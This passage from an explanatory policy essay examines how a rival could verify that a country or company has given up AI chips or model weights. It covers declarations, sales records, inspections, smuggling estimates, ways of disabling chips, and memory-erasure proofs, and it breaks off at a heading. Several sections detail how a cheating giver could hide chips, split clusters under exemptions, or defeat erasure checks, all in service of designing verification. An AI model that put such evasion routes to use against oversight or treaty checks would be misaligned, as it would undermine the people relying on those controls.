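# Chips or Model Weights: What a Verified Offer to Give Up Advanced AI Should Cover

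## What compute and weights are, and what it would mean to give them up

Compute and weights are the two main assets of a country or company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the physical capacity to train and run AI models, chiefly specialised chips in data centres. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. A party that leads in AI might offer to give up one or both, and its rivals would want proof that it had done so.

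The likeliest motive for offering to give up advanced AI is fear of what rivals might do as one's lead grows. In 1960 the strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that a nation close to having a weapon capable of an overwhelming surprise attack may have reason to renounce it, so that a desperate enemy doesn't strike first while it still can. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cites the passage because some policymakers now take the same danger seriously for AI. Schelling added the condition "if there is any possible way to do so", and with AI the hard part is meeting that condition.

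Such a deal has a giver, which gives up an ability it already has, and a verifier, which the giver must convince. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for checking compliance with rules on AI training, Shavit (2023) assumes that the inspected party will cheat whenever it can do so and still appear compliant. A verifier facing a rival state should assume at least as much.

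### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of a great many simple processing units connected to each other. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. To train the network, chips run examples through it, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to adapt or improve it. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original computation but a good deal of skilled labour.

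The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is called a FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. One H100, a data-centre chip from the American designer Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. Training runs commonly get around half of the theoretical maximum out of their chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 23,000 H100s for 100 days. Analysts also use the H100 as a common unit, adding up chips of different kinds as "H100-equivalents" by computing power.

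Running the finished model is called inference. The chips load the weights, take in a question or task, and compute an answer. This does not change the weights, so the same file can be used indefinitely, in as many copies as the available chips can hold. Even a medium-sized model needs more than one chip to run quickly, but a few copies need very little hardware compared with the cluster that trained them. Serving millions of users takes much more hardware. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, also use more computation per answer.

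An AI lead depends on more than chips and weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and adds the human talent that combines them. A giver that surrendered its chips and weights would still have its know-how, meaning the algorithms, code, data recipes and experience a team needs to train a model again. Inspectors cannot confiscate what engineers know, and few free societies would allow them to try. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats verifying limits on research as a separate problem. For an offer about chips and weights, know-how matters mostly because it determines how fast the giver could regain its lead.

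### Why giving up is harder to prove than holding back

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements deals with limits on future activity. States might agree, for instance, that nobody trains a model above a certain size without agreed safety tests. Breaking that rule occupies thousands of chips for months, draws a lot of power, and involves people who may talk, so a verifier gets many chances to detect it.

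To relinquish something verifiably, the giver has to convince the verifier that it no longer has it anywhere. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove that one has a nuclear weapon is to detonate it. To show that it lacks the capability, it has to gather various kinds of evidence, and some doubt will remain. Even if the giver opens every laboratory on a list to inspection, the verifier can't be sure the list is complete. A hidden file is also harder to detect than a forbidden training run because it gives off no heat.

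Arms inspectors can narrow the gap by starting from declarations, since a finite list of sites and objects gives them definite statements to test. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and Baker and colleagues build their framework for AI on the same two questions. Relinquishment succeeds only if the declaration is complete.

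Verifying that chips have been given up is much easier if the total is known. Suppose a verifier is confident that a giver acquired a million chips and has watched 980,000 of them go out of use. Then at most 20,000 undeclared chips remain, meaning chips that the giver still holds without the verifier's knowledge. These figures are invented, but Harack and colleagues recommend this method for any input whose quantity is known and finite. They caution that secret production would make the count wrong, though money and staff committed to known factories cannot be used to run secret ones. The method does not work for weights, because nobody can say how many copies of a file there were to start with, and destroying 980,000 of them would not show whether another exists.

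"Giving up" chips can also mean several things, and a drafter should notice which one is being offered. The giver might destroy the chips, hand them to someone else, or keep them under monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight verification proposals, bases its own control regime on gathering chips into monitored facilities. Monitoring chips is closer to limiting them than to giving them up, because the chips still work and their owner could try to take them back.

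### A chip is an object and a weight file is information

Economists call a good "rival" when one person's use of it prevents another's. Chips are rival goods because computing time taken by one user is unavailable to anyone else, and a giver who ships a chip abroad no longer has it. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so a giver could hand its weights to the verifier and lose only exclusive possession of them.

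Copies of the weights are also cheap to store. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues, estimating the cost of storing data for inspectors, cite a 2024 price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. That drive could hold fourteen copies of this model, or one copy of a model with a trillion weights. Shavit warned in 2023 that once a training run is over, its owner can copy the weights without being detected.

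This contrast is behind much of the case for governing AI through its hardware. Sastry and colleagues base that case on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, repeats these four and puts another point before them, that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

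Large AI data centres are detectable because they can cover several football fields and need a lot of cooling and power, so most of them show up in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are quantifiable because inspectors can count them, and each type has measurable speed and memory.

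The supply chain for AI chips is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Two or three firms dominate production of the special memory that the chips need. *Article VI*, a set of treaty notes from 2025 on the website If Anyone Builds It, concludes that such a chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to duplicate in secret. This matters most after the handover, because a giver that has scrapped its chips has to get new ones from the same few suppliers, whose sales the verifier can monitor.

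Sastry and colleagues also scored the other ingredients of AI on these four properties. Compute rates high on all of them. The trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high on concentration. The concentration score reflects how few organisations can produce a leading model, so it is a poor guide to how many could hold a copy, and therefore to how easily weights could be controlled.

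Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent choke point. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can rent capacity in another country. Both objections also apply to relinquishment, though a little differently than to export controls. A verifier's count would miss smuggled chips, and a party that had given up its own chips could regain the ability by renting others. Better algorithms reduce the number of missing chips that a verifier can safely ignore. A verifier can still treat these as problems of quantity, which it cannot do with weights.

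Governments still try to control model weights. In January 2025 the United States put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It later rescinded the rule, but in June 2026 it was applying licence requirements to particular models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be feasible if developers can secure the weights from theft in a small number of data centres. The weights would have to be secure for as long as they have existed, so a verifier who first arrives on the day of deletion is too late to impose this condition.

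### Four abilities the giver might lose

Rivals fear what the party making the offer can do with its chips and model weights. "Giving up advanced AI" can mean giving up any of at least four different abilities.

Training a new leading model takes the largest computing clusters, months of work, a great deal of data and the know-how to combine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An earlier model's weights can help but are not required.

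Improving an existing model is a separate, cheaper ability that requires the old weights and enough chips to fine-tune them. The Safety Report finds that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training, and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. Distillation, a shortcut in which one model learns from another's outputs, has worked with as few as 1,000 examples from a top model. A rival who worries about being overtaken would want the giver to lose both this ability and the first.

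Running a model at mass scale means holding millions of conversations, or keeping a large number of AI agents at work writing software, doing research or probing foreign networks. This requires the weights, but the number of chips determines the scale. A fleet of chips large enough to matter strategically is as visible as a training cluster.

The last ability is running a few copies for one dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen or finding a way into a power grid. It requires the weights and little else. Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running individual copies. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips over several months, though they acknowledge that a leading model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. Many compute-based schemes deliberately leave small-scale use uncovered, because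 covering it would mean policing ordinary computers. Agreements therefore tend to include a small-cluster exemption, a number of chips that anyone may hold without monitoring. The published treaty draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets this number at 16 H100-equivalents.

### The four possible cases

The giver can either keep or give up each of the two assets, compute and weights, which makes four cases. The verifier has a different question to answer in each case.

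| | Weights kept | Weights given up |
|---|---|---|
| Chips kept | Can promises about future use satisfy a rival while the giver still holds everything? | How soon could the giver train a replacement, and can anyone show that no copy survived? |
| Chips given up | What could the old model still do, and how far could the giver improve it, on whatever chips remain? | How much of the lead could hidden chips and a hidden copy restore together, and how fast could know-how rebuild the rest? |

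In the top left case, nothing is given up. Most verification research addresses this case, and it is the baseline that any real offer has to beat. The 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy involved the same choice between physical material and information.

"Given up" in this table never quite means given up completely. A giver without its declared chips may still have undeclared chips, an exempt cluster or a rented data centre abroad. A giver without its own weights can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, and those files can't be recalled by treaty after release. In each case, the verifier has to judge how far the giver's remaining capability falls short of the lead it started with.

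## Counting the chips and putting them out of use

To check that a giver has surrendered its chips, a verifier has to know how many there were. The giver declares an initial figure, and the verifier then spends months or years looking for errors in it.

The most detailed published procedure for counting chips is in an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft would keep chips running in monitored buildings, which is not relinquishment. But a giver also has to find its chips before it can scrap them, and its verifier has to be sure that none were missed.

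### The declaration

Under the MIRI draft, anyone who owns more than a handful of AI chips must report them to their own government, which shares the reports with foreign verifiers. The duty has to fall on owners, because some of the best-known AI companies own very few chips. Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the notes to a dataset on who uses the world's chips. If only AI developers had to report the chips they own, the reports would miss most of the hardware behind their models.

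The parties also have to agree on what counts as one chip. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, a public tally with data up to October 2026, counts one rack of a recent Nvidia type as 72 chips. It also separates chips in operation from those that owners are still installing or have only announced. A declaration needs similar categories, plus ones for spare and broken chips, since chips stored in a warehouse draw no power and are easy to leave out. The index has exact numbers for national supercomputers but only estimates or announced plans for large companies. A verifier therefore has to ask for private records to build its baseline.

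### Sales and factory records

The next step is to compare the declaration with the records of the companies that made and sold the chips. MIRI's drafters would collect several years of sales data from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from firms that build chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. Even a secret government programme, they argue, probably got its chips from a traceable seller at some point. The sum is:

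undeclared chips = chips acquired − chips declared − chips scrapped or sold on

The number of missing chips is a small difference between large numbers, so a small error in the records can be larger than the number itself. If a giver acquired 20 million chips and the records are accurate to within 1%, the result could be off by 200,000 chips even if the giver has hidden none. To notice 20,000 missing chips from records alone, the verifier would have to know the total to within 0.1%.

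Breakages make the chips harder to count. If 2% of chips fail each year (an invented figure), a giver with 20 million chips writes off 400,000 a year, and some of those could be working chips being sent to a secret site. The drafters suggest that governments buy up broken chips to certify their destruction, and that investigators watch the repair trade. Factory output can be checked separately, because each AI chip of a given type needs a fixed number of special memory stacks. A factory that under-reports its output also has to explain where the memory went.

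A verifier could instead look for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* but preferred to track the chips. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and improvements in distributed training, which splits work on one model across networked sites, could allow many unremarkable buildings to replace a conspicuous one. They give sites of about 5,000 chips as an example. Chips are also more directly tied than buildings to the activity that worries the verifier, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

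Scher and Thiergart would still watch data centres, but they expect counting chips to be more reliable. They would locate each chip once, at the factory or on a first inspection, and then keep it under observation. In a monitoring regime, observation lasts as long as the agreement, and the owner has another chance to divert chips every year. If the giver destroys its chips, observation is needed only until they are destroyed.

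### Inspectors, satellites and informants

Inspectors visit the declared sites to check that the chips are there. Under MIRI's draft, teams would go to the largest data centres on the first day, with surveillance from the air so that nobody can carry chips out during the count. Monitoring should cover every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, with the smallest ones following within two years. Since most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, the verifier would account for most of the stock quickly and spend the remaining time on a small part of it.

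Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips at a declared site instead of examining every one. If a giver had replaced 1% of its declared chips with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, a sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one dummy. If the giver had replaced only 0.1%, inspectors would need to check about 5,000. An inspector can expose a dummy by running a known calculation on it. Checking that the list is correct therefore takes fairly little effort, and most of the work goes into finding sites that are not on it.

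Power use and heat reveal large data centres. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size needs a substation and transmission lines that satellites can see. The MIRI drafters would also inspect aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use enough electricity to disguise a data centre. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public sources to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI and about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. However, it relied on Huawei's own documentation to identify the servers inside, and a secret site would have no such public documentation.

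Small or idle clusters are harder to find. MIRI's drafters rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help below that. Chips that are switched off produce no heat, however many there are. At 72 to a rack, 20,000 chips fit into about 280 racks, which a giver could keep in an ordinary warehouse until inspectors stopped looking.

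For these, the verifier depends on informants. A working cluster involves operators, cooling technicians, hardware vendors and researchers, any of whom may talk. The MIRI draft would protect informants and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum, and void any contract that forbids them to report hidden chips. The drafters rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size down to 16 chips. They expect informants to come forward because states would sign such an agreement only when fear of AI was widespread. That reasoning may not hold for a state that gives up its lead under pressure from a rival, because its engineers might well regard hiding a few thousand chips as patriotic.

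Rival governments would also use their own satellites, intercepted communications and agents, and the draft forbids parties to obstruct them. A good enough lead can trigger a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that is not on the list. The host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving. The draft allows up to 20 such visits a year per country.

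The weak point of challenge inspections is that they require consensus in the agreement's Executive Council. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. An offer to give up advanced AI should not let the party making it veto inspections.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Estimating the remainder requires figures for the world's stock of chips and the share that could escape. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock would grow from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At a constant growth rate, it would be a little over 40 million at the end of 2026. This is only a forecast, but it is good enough for an example.

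The best-known estimate of how many chips could be traced comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, AI 2040's *Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence and to let each other inspect their data centres. The group thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario.

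The group also gives a more optimistic figure of 0.1%, the low end of its 80% confidence interval. If the interval leaves equal chances on either side, the forecasters see about a one in ten chance of keeping the hidden share that low or lower, so a drafter should not rely on it. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and it remains substantially uncertain.

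A giver with 20 million H100-equivalents, about half of the world total, would still have 20,000 if 0.1% of them stayed hidden, and 300,000 if 1.5% did. Even 20,000 is close to the 23,000 H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days, and far more than the giver would need to run a model whose weights it had kept.

An offer should state the tolerable remainder as a number of H100-equivalents, because the number of chips in a given percentage depends on the total. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% both to all existing chips and to China's chips alone. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world's chips, but it would be 1.5% of a national stock of 33 million. At the forecast rate of growth, a fixed percentage would also allow more than twice as many chips a year later.

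Hidden chips lose their value slowly. The American think tank IFP found that developers trained leading models on earlier generations of AI chips for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. If the giver's rivals keep building, its hidden chips will matter less over time, because world computing power would grow about 25-fold in four years at the forecast rate. If the rivals have stopped too, the hidden chips will stay useful until they break.

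### What smuggling says about the count

American export controls have already tested how well governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many have got there anyway. In November 2025 the MIRI drafters thought smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. A year later, *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That could mean as many as 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

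Chips reach China by fairly ordinary routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings to identify purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership structure behind a large chip importer. Chinese firms also rent chips and use them remotely. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese firms, and US authorities have investigated whether it also smuggled chips into China.

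If the estimate of 1.5 million smuggled chips is right, and each is equivalent to only one H100, smugglers have diverted between 3% and 4% of the world's stock. That is more than double the share that Plan A's forecasters expect to stay hidden, and it suggests that counting chips to within 0.1% would be difficult.

Still, the comparison is too harsh. No foreign inspectors were working inside China, and the sellers had little reason to look closely at their customers. Grunewald recalls that Nvidia's chief executive insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Under a relinquishment deal, the verifier would have inspectors on the ground and access to sales records.

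Smuggling also changes where chips are without changing how many exist. If Nvidia sold a chip to a buyer in Malaysia and it is no longer there, a worldwide count would show the loss, but a count of only the giver's own purchases would not. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the American security think tank CNAS, puts 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI in the United States and China. On the forecast above, the other 10% would be about 4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than ten times the 300,000 in the example, so other countries would have to open their records too.

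A newer method, looking for traces of chips in AI models, might help. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers found traces of a restricted Nvidia chip type in Chinese AI models. Such traces can reveal smuggled chips if their owners release their models, but the owner of a secret cluster can keep its models to itself.

The other method is to have each chip report its position. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies limits how far it can be from each server. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place. Nvidia plans to require location checks from chip-rental companies outside the United States but has not said when they will start, according to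 Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Its tracking tool covers 100,000 chips, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that a chip has left Singapore, but not to identify the building it is in. The MIRI drafters also doubt that today's chips could withstand tampering by a state, and would use such tracking only as a supplement.

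### The small-cluster exemption

The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. It sets the limit this low so that a single exempt cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the largest training run it would allow. A lower limit would require registering individual graphics cards in universities and small businesses, which the draft does not propose at any point.

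The limit applies to each cluster and doesn't cap the number of clusters. For roughly $625 million, a giver could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents in 1,250 exempt clusters of 16, each in a different place. Training a model across these clusters over the internet would break the draft's separate rules on distributed training, but an inspector would have to detect it. A single cluster of 16 H100s also has enough memory to run a very large model, which matters if the giver still has the model's weights.

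An exemption meant for harmless third parties is too generous for the country making the offer. The offer could cap the number of exempt chips nationwide and require the country's government, its contractors and its AI companies to declare all their chips, whatever the cluster size. Verifiers would still miss some chips, but they could compare the total with sales records.

### Putting the chips out of use

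After listing the chips, the parties have to decide what to do with them. The options below differ in how a verifier can check them and how quickly the giver could reverse them. The times are rough estimates.

| Method | How the verifier checks it | How long the giver needs to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Power meters, heat images, visits | Minutes to hours |
| Sealing the halls | Tamper-evident seals, cameras, repeat counts | Hours to days |
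| Removing parts | Inventory of the parts, kept under guard | Days to months, depending on the supply of spares |
| Moving chips to a third country | Counts on departure and arrival | Until the host returns them or the giver replaces them |
| Destroying | Tests on a sample, serial numbers, witnesses | Until the giver obtains new chips |

Switching off the chips is barely a concession, although it can serve as a first gesture while inspectors travel. Sealing them is more useful because cameras would record the giver breaking the seals. But this only warns the verifier, who must be able to respond within days, because a government that decides to take back its data centres can have them running in that time.

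How well removing parts keeps chips out of use depends on how hard the parts are to replace. Cables and network switches connect separate chips into a training cluster, but they are ordinary goods that a giver could stockpile in advance. The most important memory is in the same package as the processor, so technicians cannot remove and refit it as they would in a desktop computer. In practice, a verifier that wants scarce parts has to take away the boards that carry the chips, so it might as well take custody of the chips themselves.

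Destruction is the only method that lets the verifier stop monitoring afterward. Before destruction, a giver might cheat by presenting broken or obsolete chips and keeping the good ones. To catch this, inspectors can match serial numbers against sales records and run a test calculation on a random sample before the chips are crushed. At the price MIRI quotes for H100s, 20 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $625 billion. The true figure would be lower because newer chips deliver more computing power for the money, but few governments would agree to this as an opening move.

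The MIRI drafters would require a state that withdraws from their agreement to hand over its clusters or make them permanently inoperable. They also list ways to make withdrawal harder, such as having the United States and China install killswitches in each other's clusters, or requiring all new chips to have locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Such devices would let a state that gives up advanced AI keep using its chips for peaceful purposes, but they have to survive attack by that state. One candidate is a secure processor attached to each chip, with a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The rival could also use a killswitch to shut down the other state's data centres in a crisis that has nothing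 to do with AI.

Putting the chips in a third country avoids some of these problems. If the giver broke the agreement, others could confiscate or destroy the chips there. The giver would have to trust the host country, and the verifier would have to be sure that the giver could not use the chips remotely.

### How long replacement would take

A giver that destroys its chips can replace them if it can still buy more. Under the AI 2027 forecast, factories add more than 50 million H100-equivalents to the world's stock during 2027, or about a million a week. A giver's 20 million would then equal between four and five months of world production. If the giver could buy half of that production, it would replace its chips in less than a year, and the new ones would be better.

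Rebuilding takes somewhat longer if the giver has to demolish its buildings too. xAI says it built the first stage of its original Colossus data centre in 122 days, inside an existing factory. Most projects take much longer because they need new buildings and grid connections. A giver that scraps its chips but keeps its empty halls, with their substations and cooling, therefore keeps the part of a data centre that takes longest to replace.

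Control over new sales makes the loss last. In Plan A, both governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check compliance. If such a ban holds, the side that gave up its chips has to make its own replacements, which takes years even for the world's best manufacturer. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, even though it had its own engineers and full access to foreign machinery.

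China's experience gives some idea of how long it takes without that access. China has had strong reasons to build its own chip industry since the export controls of 2022, as well as a huge industrial base and plenty of electricity. Cottier and Bye nevertheless find that Huawei, its largest developer of AI chips, still lags behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency. They expect the Horinger campus to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. If they are right, six years will not have been enough to catch up, even for a country that kept its existing chips and could smuggle or rent more.

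A giver that also surrendered its chipmaking equipment would probably need a decade or more to rebuild the whole supply chain. MIRI's draft agreement lists this equipment among the assets that a withdrawing state must hand over or disable. The rest of this section covers items the giver has already bought, which it could buy again if suppliers were willing to sell.

The United States and its allies could cut off most countries' supply of chips by refusing to sell to them. If the United States were the country giving up advanced AI, the verifier would need assurances from the governments of Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML. Neither is a party to a bargain between Washington and Beijing, so whoever drafts it would have to bring them in.

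### The civilian cost

The chips used to train new models are also used to answer customers' questions, write software for businesses and run scientific simulations. A giver that destroys them loses those services along with its lead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two illustrative breakdowns of how an AI company might use its compute. Without a slowdown, research to make models more capable takes 66%, leaving about a third for other work. If the company deliberately slows down, that research falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

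The second breakdown suggests a cheaper offer, in which the giver scraps the chips it used for research and keeps those that serve the public. Owners would find this much easier to accept. The MIRI draft similarly lets people keep using existing models in monitored facilities. It also proposes paying owners to cooperate, by buying their chips outright or subsidising electricity at approved sites.

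But the verifier would then have to watch what the remaining chips do, since a chip that serves customers during the day can do research at night. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error in a company's reported use of compute to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. Suppose the giver in the example kept 51% of its 20 million chips for customers. A 6% error would hide the work of about 600,000 chips, twice as many as the giver would have if 1.5% of its original stock had escaped the count.

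## Deleting the weights and what a verifier can prove about it

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if its developer stores each weight in one byte, or 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, with some loss of quality. The giver can delete the file very quickly without giving up any hardware, but convincing a rival that the model is gone is hard.

There is usually more than one file to delete. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training, and later make fine-tuned variants, compressed copies and backups. Each data centre that runs the model for customers also needs a copy. If the giver promises to delete "the model" and doesn't list all of these, it could keep something nearly as good without breaking that promise.

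### Proof of secure erasure

An ordinary delete command is poor evidence that the weights are gone. It often just marks the space as free and leaves the data in place, and the verifier would have to trust the giver's own software to report even that. A proof of secure erasure instead requires the giver to fill the device's memory with other data. If a device has room for exactly one terabyte and now holds one terabyte of fresh random numbers, it can't also hold the weights.

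In the modern version, the verifier first sends random data, or a short recipe for generating it, and the giver's machine fills its entire memory with the data. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, and the machine must return each one correctly within a strict time limit. Random data cannot be compressed, so a giver that keeps space for the weights has to discard some of the data without knowing which locations the verifier will check.

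If a giver keeps a one-terabyte model on a server with 15 terabytes of storage, one fifteenth of the fill will be missing, and the giver has only about a 0.1% chance of answering all 100 of a verifier's questions correctly. Smaller amounts of hidden data take more questions to detect. To have a 99% chance of detecting one hidden gigabyte on the same server, the verifier would need about 69,000 questions, which take little more than a minute at a millisecond each.

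The method of proving erasure comes from *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010), which addressed how to clear malware from sensors and other small devices before loading new software. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill the device's whole memory, and the device sends them back. The proof holds however much computing power a cheating device has, but it assumes that the verifier knows the memory's size, that the hardware is unaltered, and that the device communicates with no one else during the test. Without that last condition, the device could pass the bits to an accomplice and fetch them back when asked.

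Sending the whole fill is also slow for large machines, so later researchers had the device generate it from a short seed. But the device can then cheat by discarding the fill and recomputing whatever the verifier asks for. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe attempts to prevent this. A 2011 protocol could erase the full memory, but its running time grew with the square of the memory's size. A faster protocol from 2014 could prove the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory.

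Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, found a way to erase nearly all of the memory without isolating the device. They make the time limit too short for a distant accomplice to reply, and they make the fill slow to rebuild. The device computes the fill with a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable number. Each number in the fill, called a label, is the hash of several earlier labels. To recover a discarded label, a cheat has to recover any missing labels that went into it, any missing labels that went into those, and so on. The pattern of dependencies guarantees that this takes many steps in sequence, even if the cheat has kept many of the other labels.

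The protocol is secure if

q < γ

where q is the number of hashes a cheat can compute in the time a question and answer take to travel between verifier and device, and γ (gamma) is the smallest number of hashes needed to rebuild a discarded label. If q were larger, the device could throw away the fill, keep the weights, and work out each answer on demand.

### Tests on AI hardware

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers, each with less than half a megabyte of memory, and found that the slower protocols could take several seconds. An AI server has tens of millions of times as much memory to erase. The engineering firm Amodo Design published the first measurements for such machines in *Memory Wipes* in 2026.

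Its engineers started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. They wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The remaining memory held a stripped-down operating system and the erasure program itself, which cannot overwrite the memory it runs in. The most complex job was working out which memory they could safely overwrite, because a mistake crashed the machine.

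They then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The server's main processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second. The engineers allowed one millisecond for the round trip, which they consider a safe overestimate, so a cheat could compute q = 40,900 hashes before the answer was due. Their method only allows powers of two for γ, so they chose the next one up, 65,536, which meets the condition with some margin.

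Most of the hashes in this method produce intermediate labels that the device later overwrites. If a single pattern covered 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 gigabytes), the device would need about 61 hours to compute 9.1 trillion labels, of which only 4.4 billion would be usable. The engineers therefore divided the memory into chunks and gave each a smaller pattern, just deep enough to satisfy the condition. They estimated that wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the shelves in a rack of newer Nvidia chips, would then take 43 minutes. They scaled this estimate up from their H200 measurements and did not wipe an actual GB200 tray.

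The 43 minutes do not include the time needed to fill the disks, which are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours to fill. Writing to several drives at once may help, but Amodo had not yet tried it.

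A day of downtime is a serious drawback for routine monitoring, which might involve regular memory wipes, but it matters much less if the giver is deleting its weights for good. The giver can pull out the drives and shred them in front of inspectors, since drives are cheap compared with the chips. It then needs the erasure protocol only for the memory on the boards it wants to keep.

Amodo published a correction to its first results because the original calculation left out part of the requirement that the fill contain only labels that are hard to rebuild. The figures above come from the corrected version. In a real agreement, the giver's engineers might be the first to notice such a mistake, and they would have no reason to mention it.

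### What the wipe can miss

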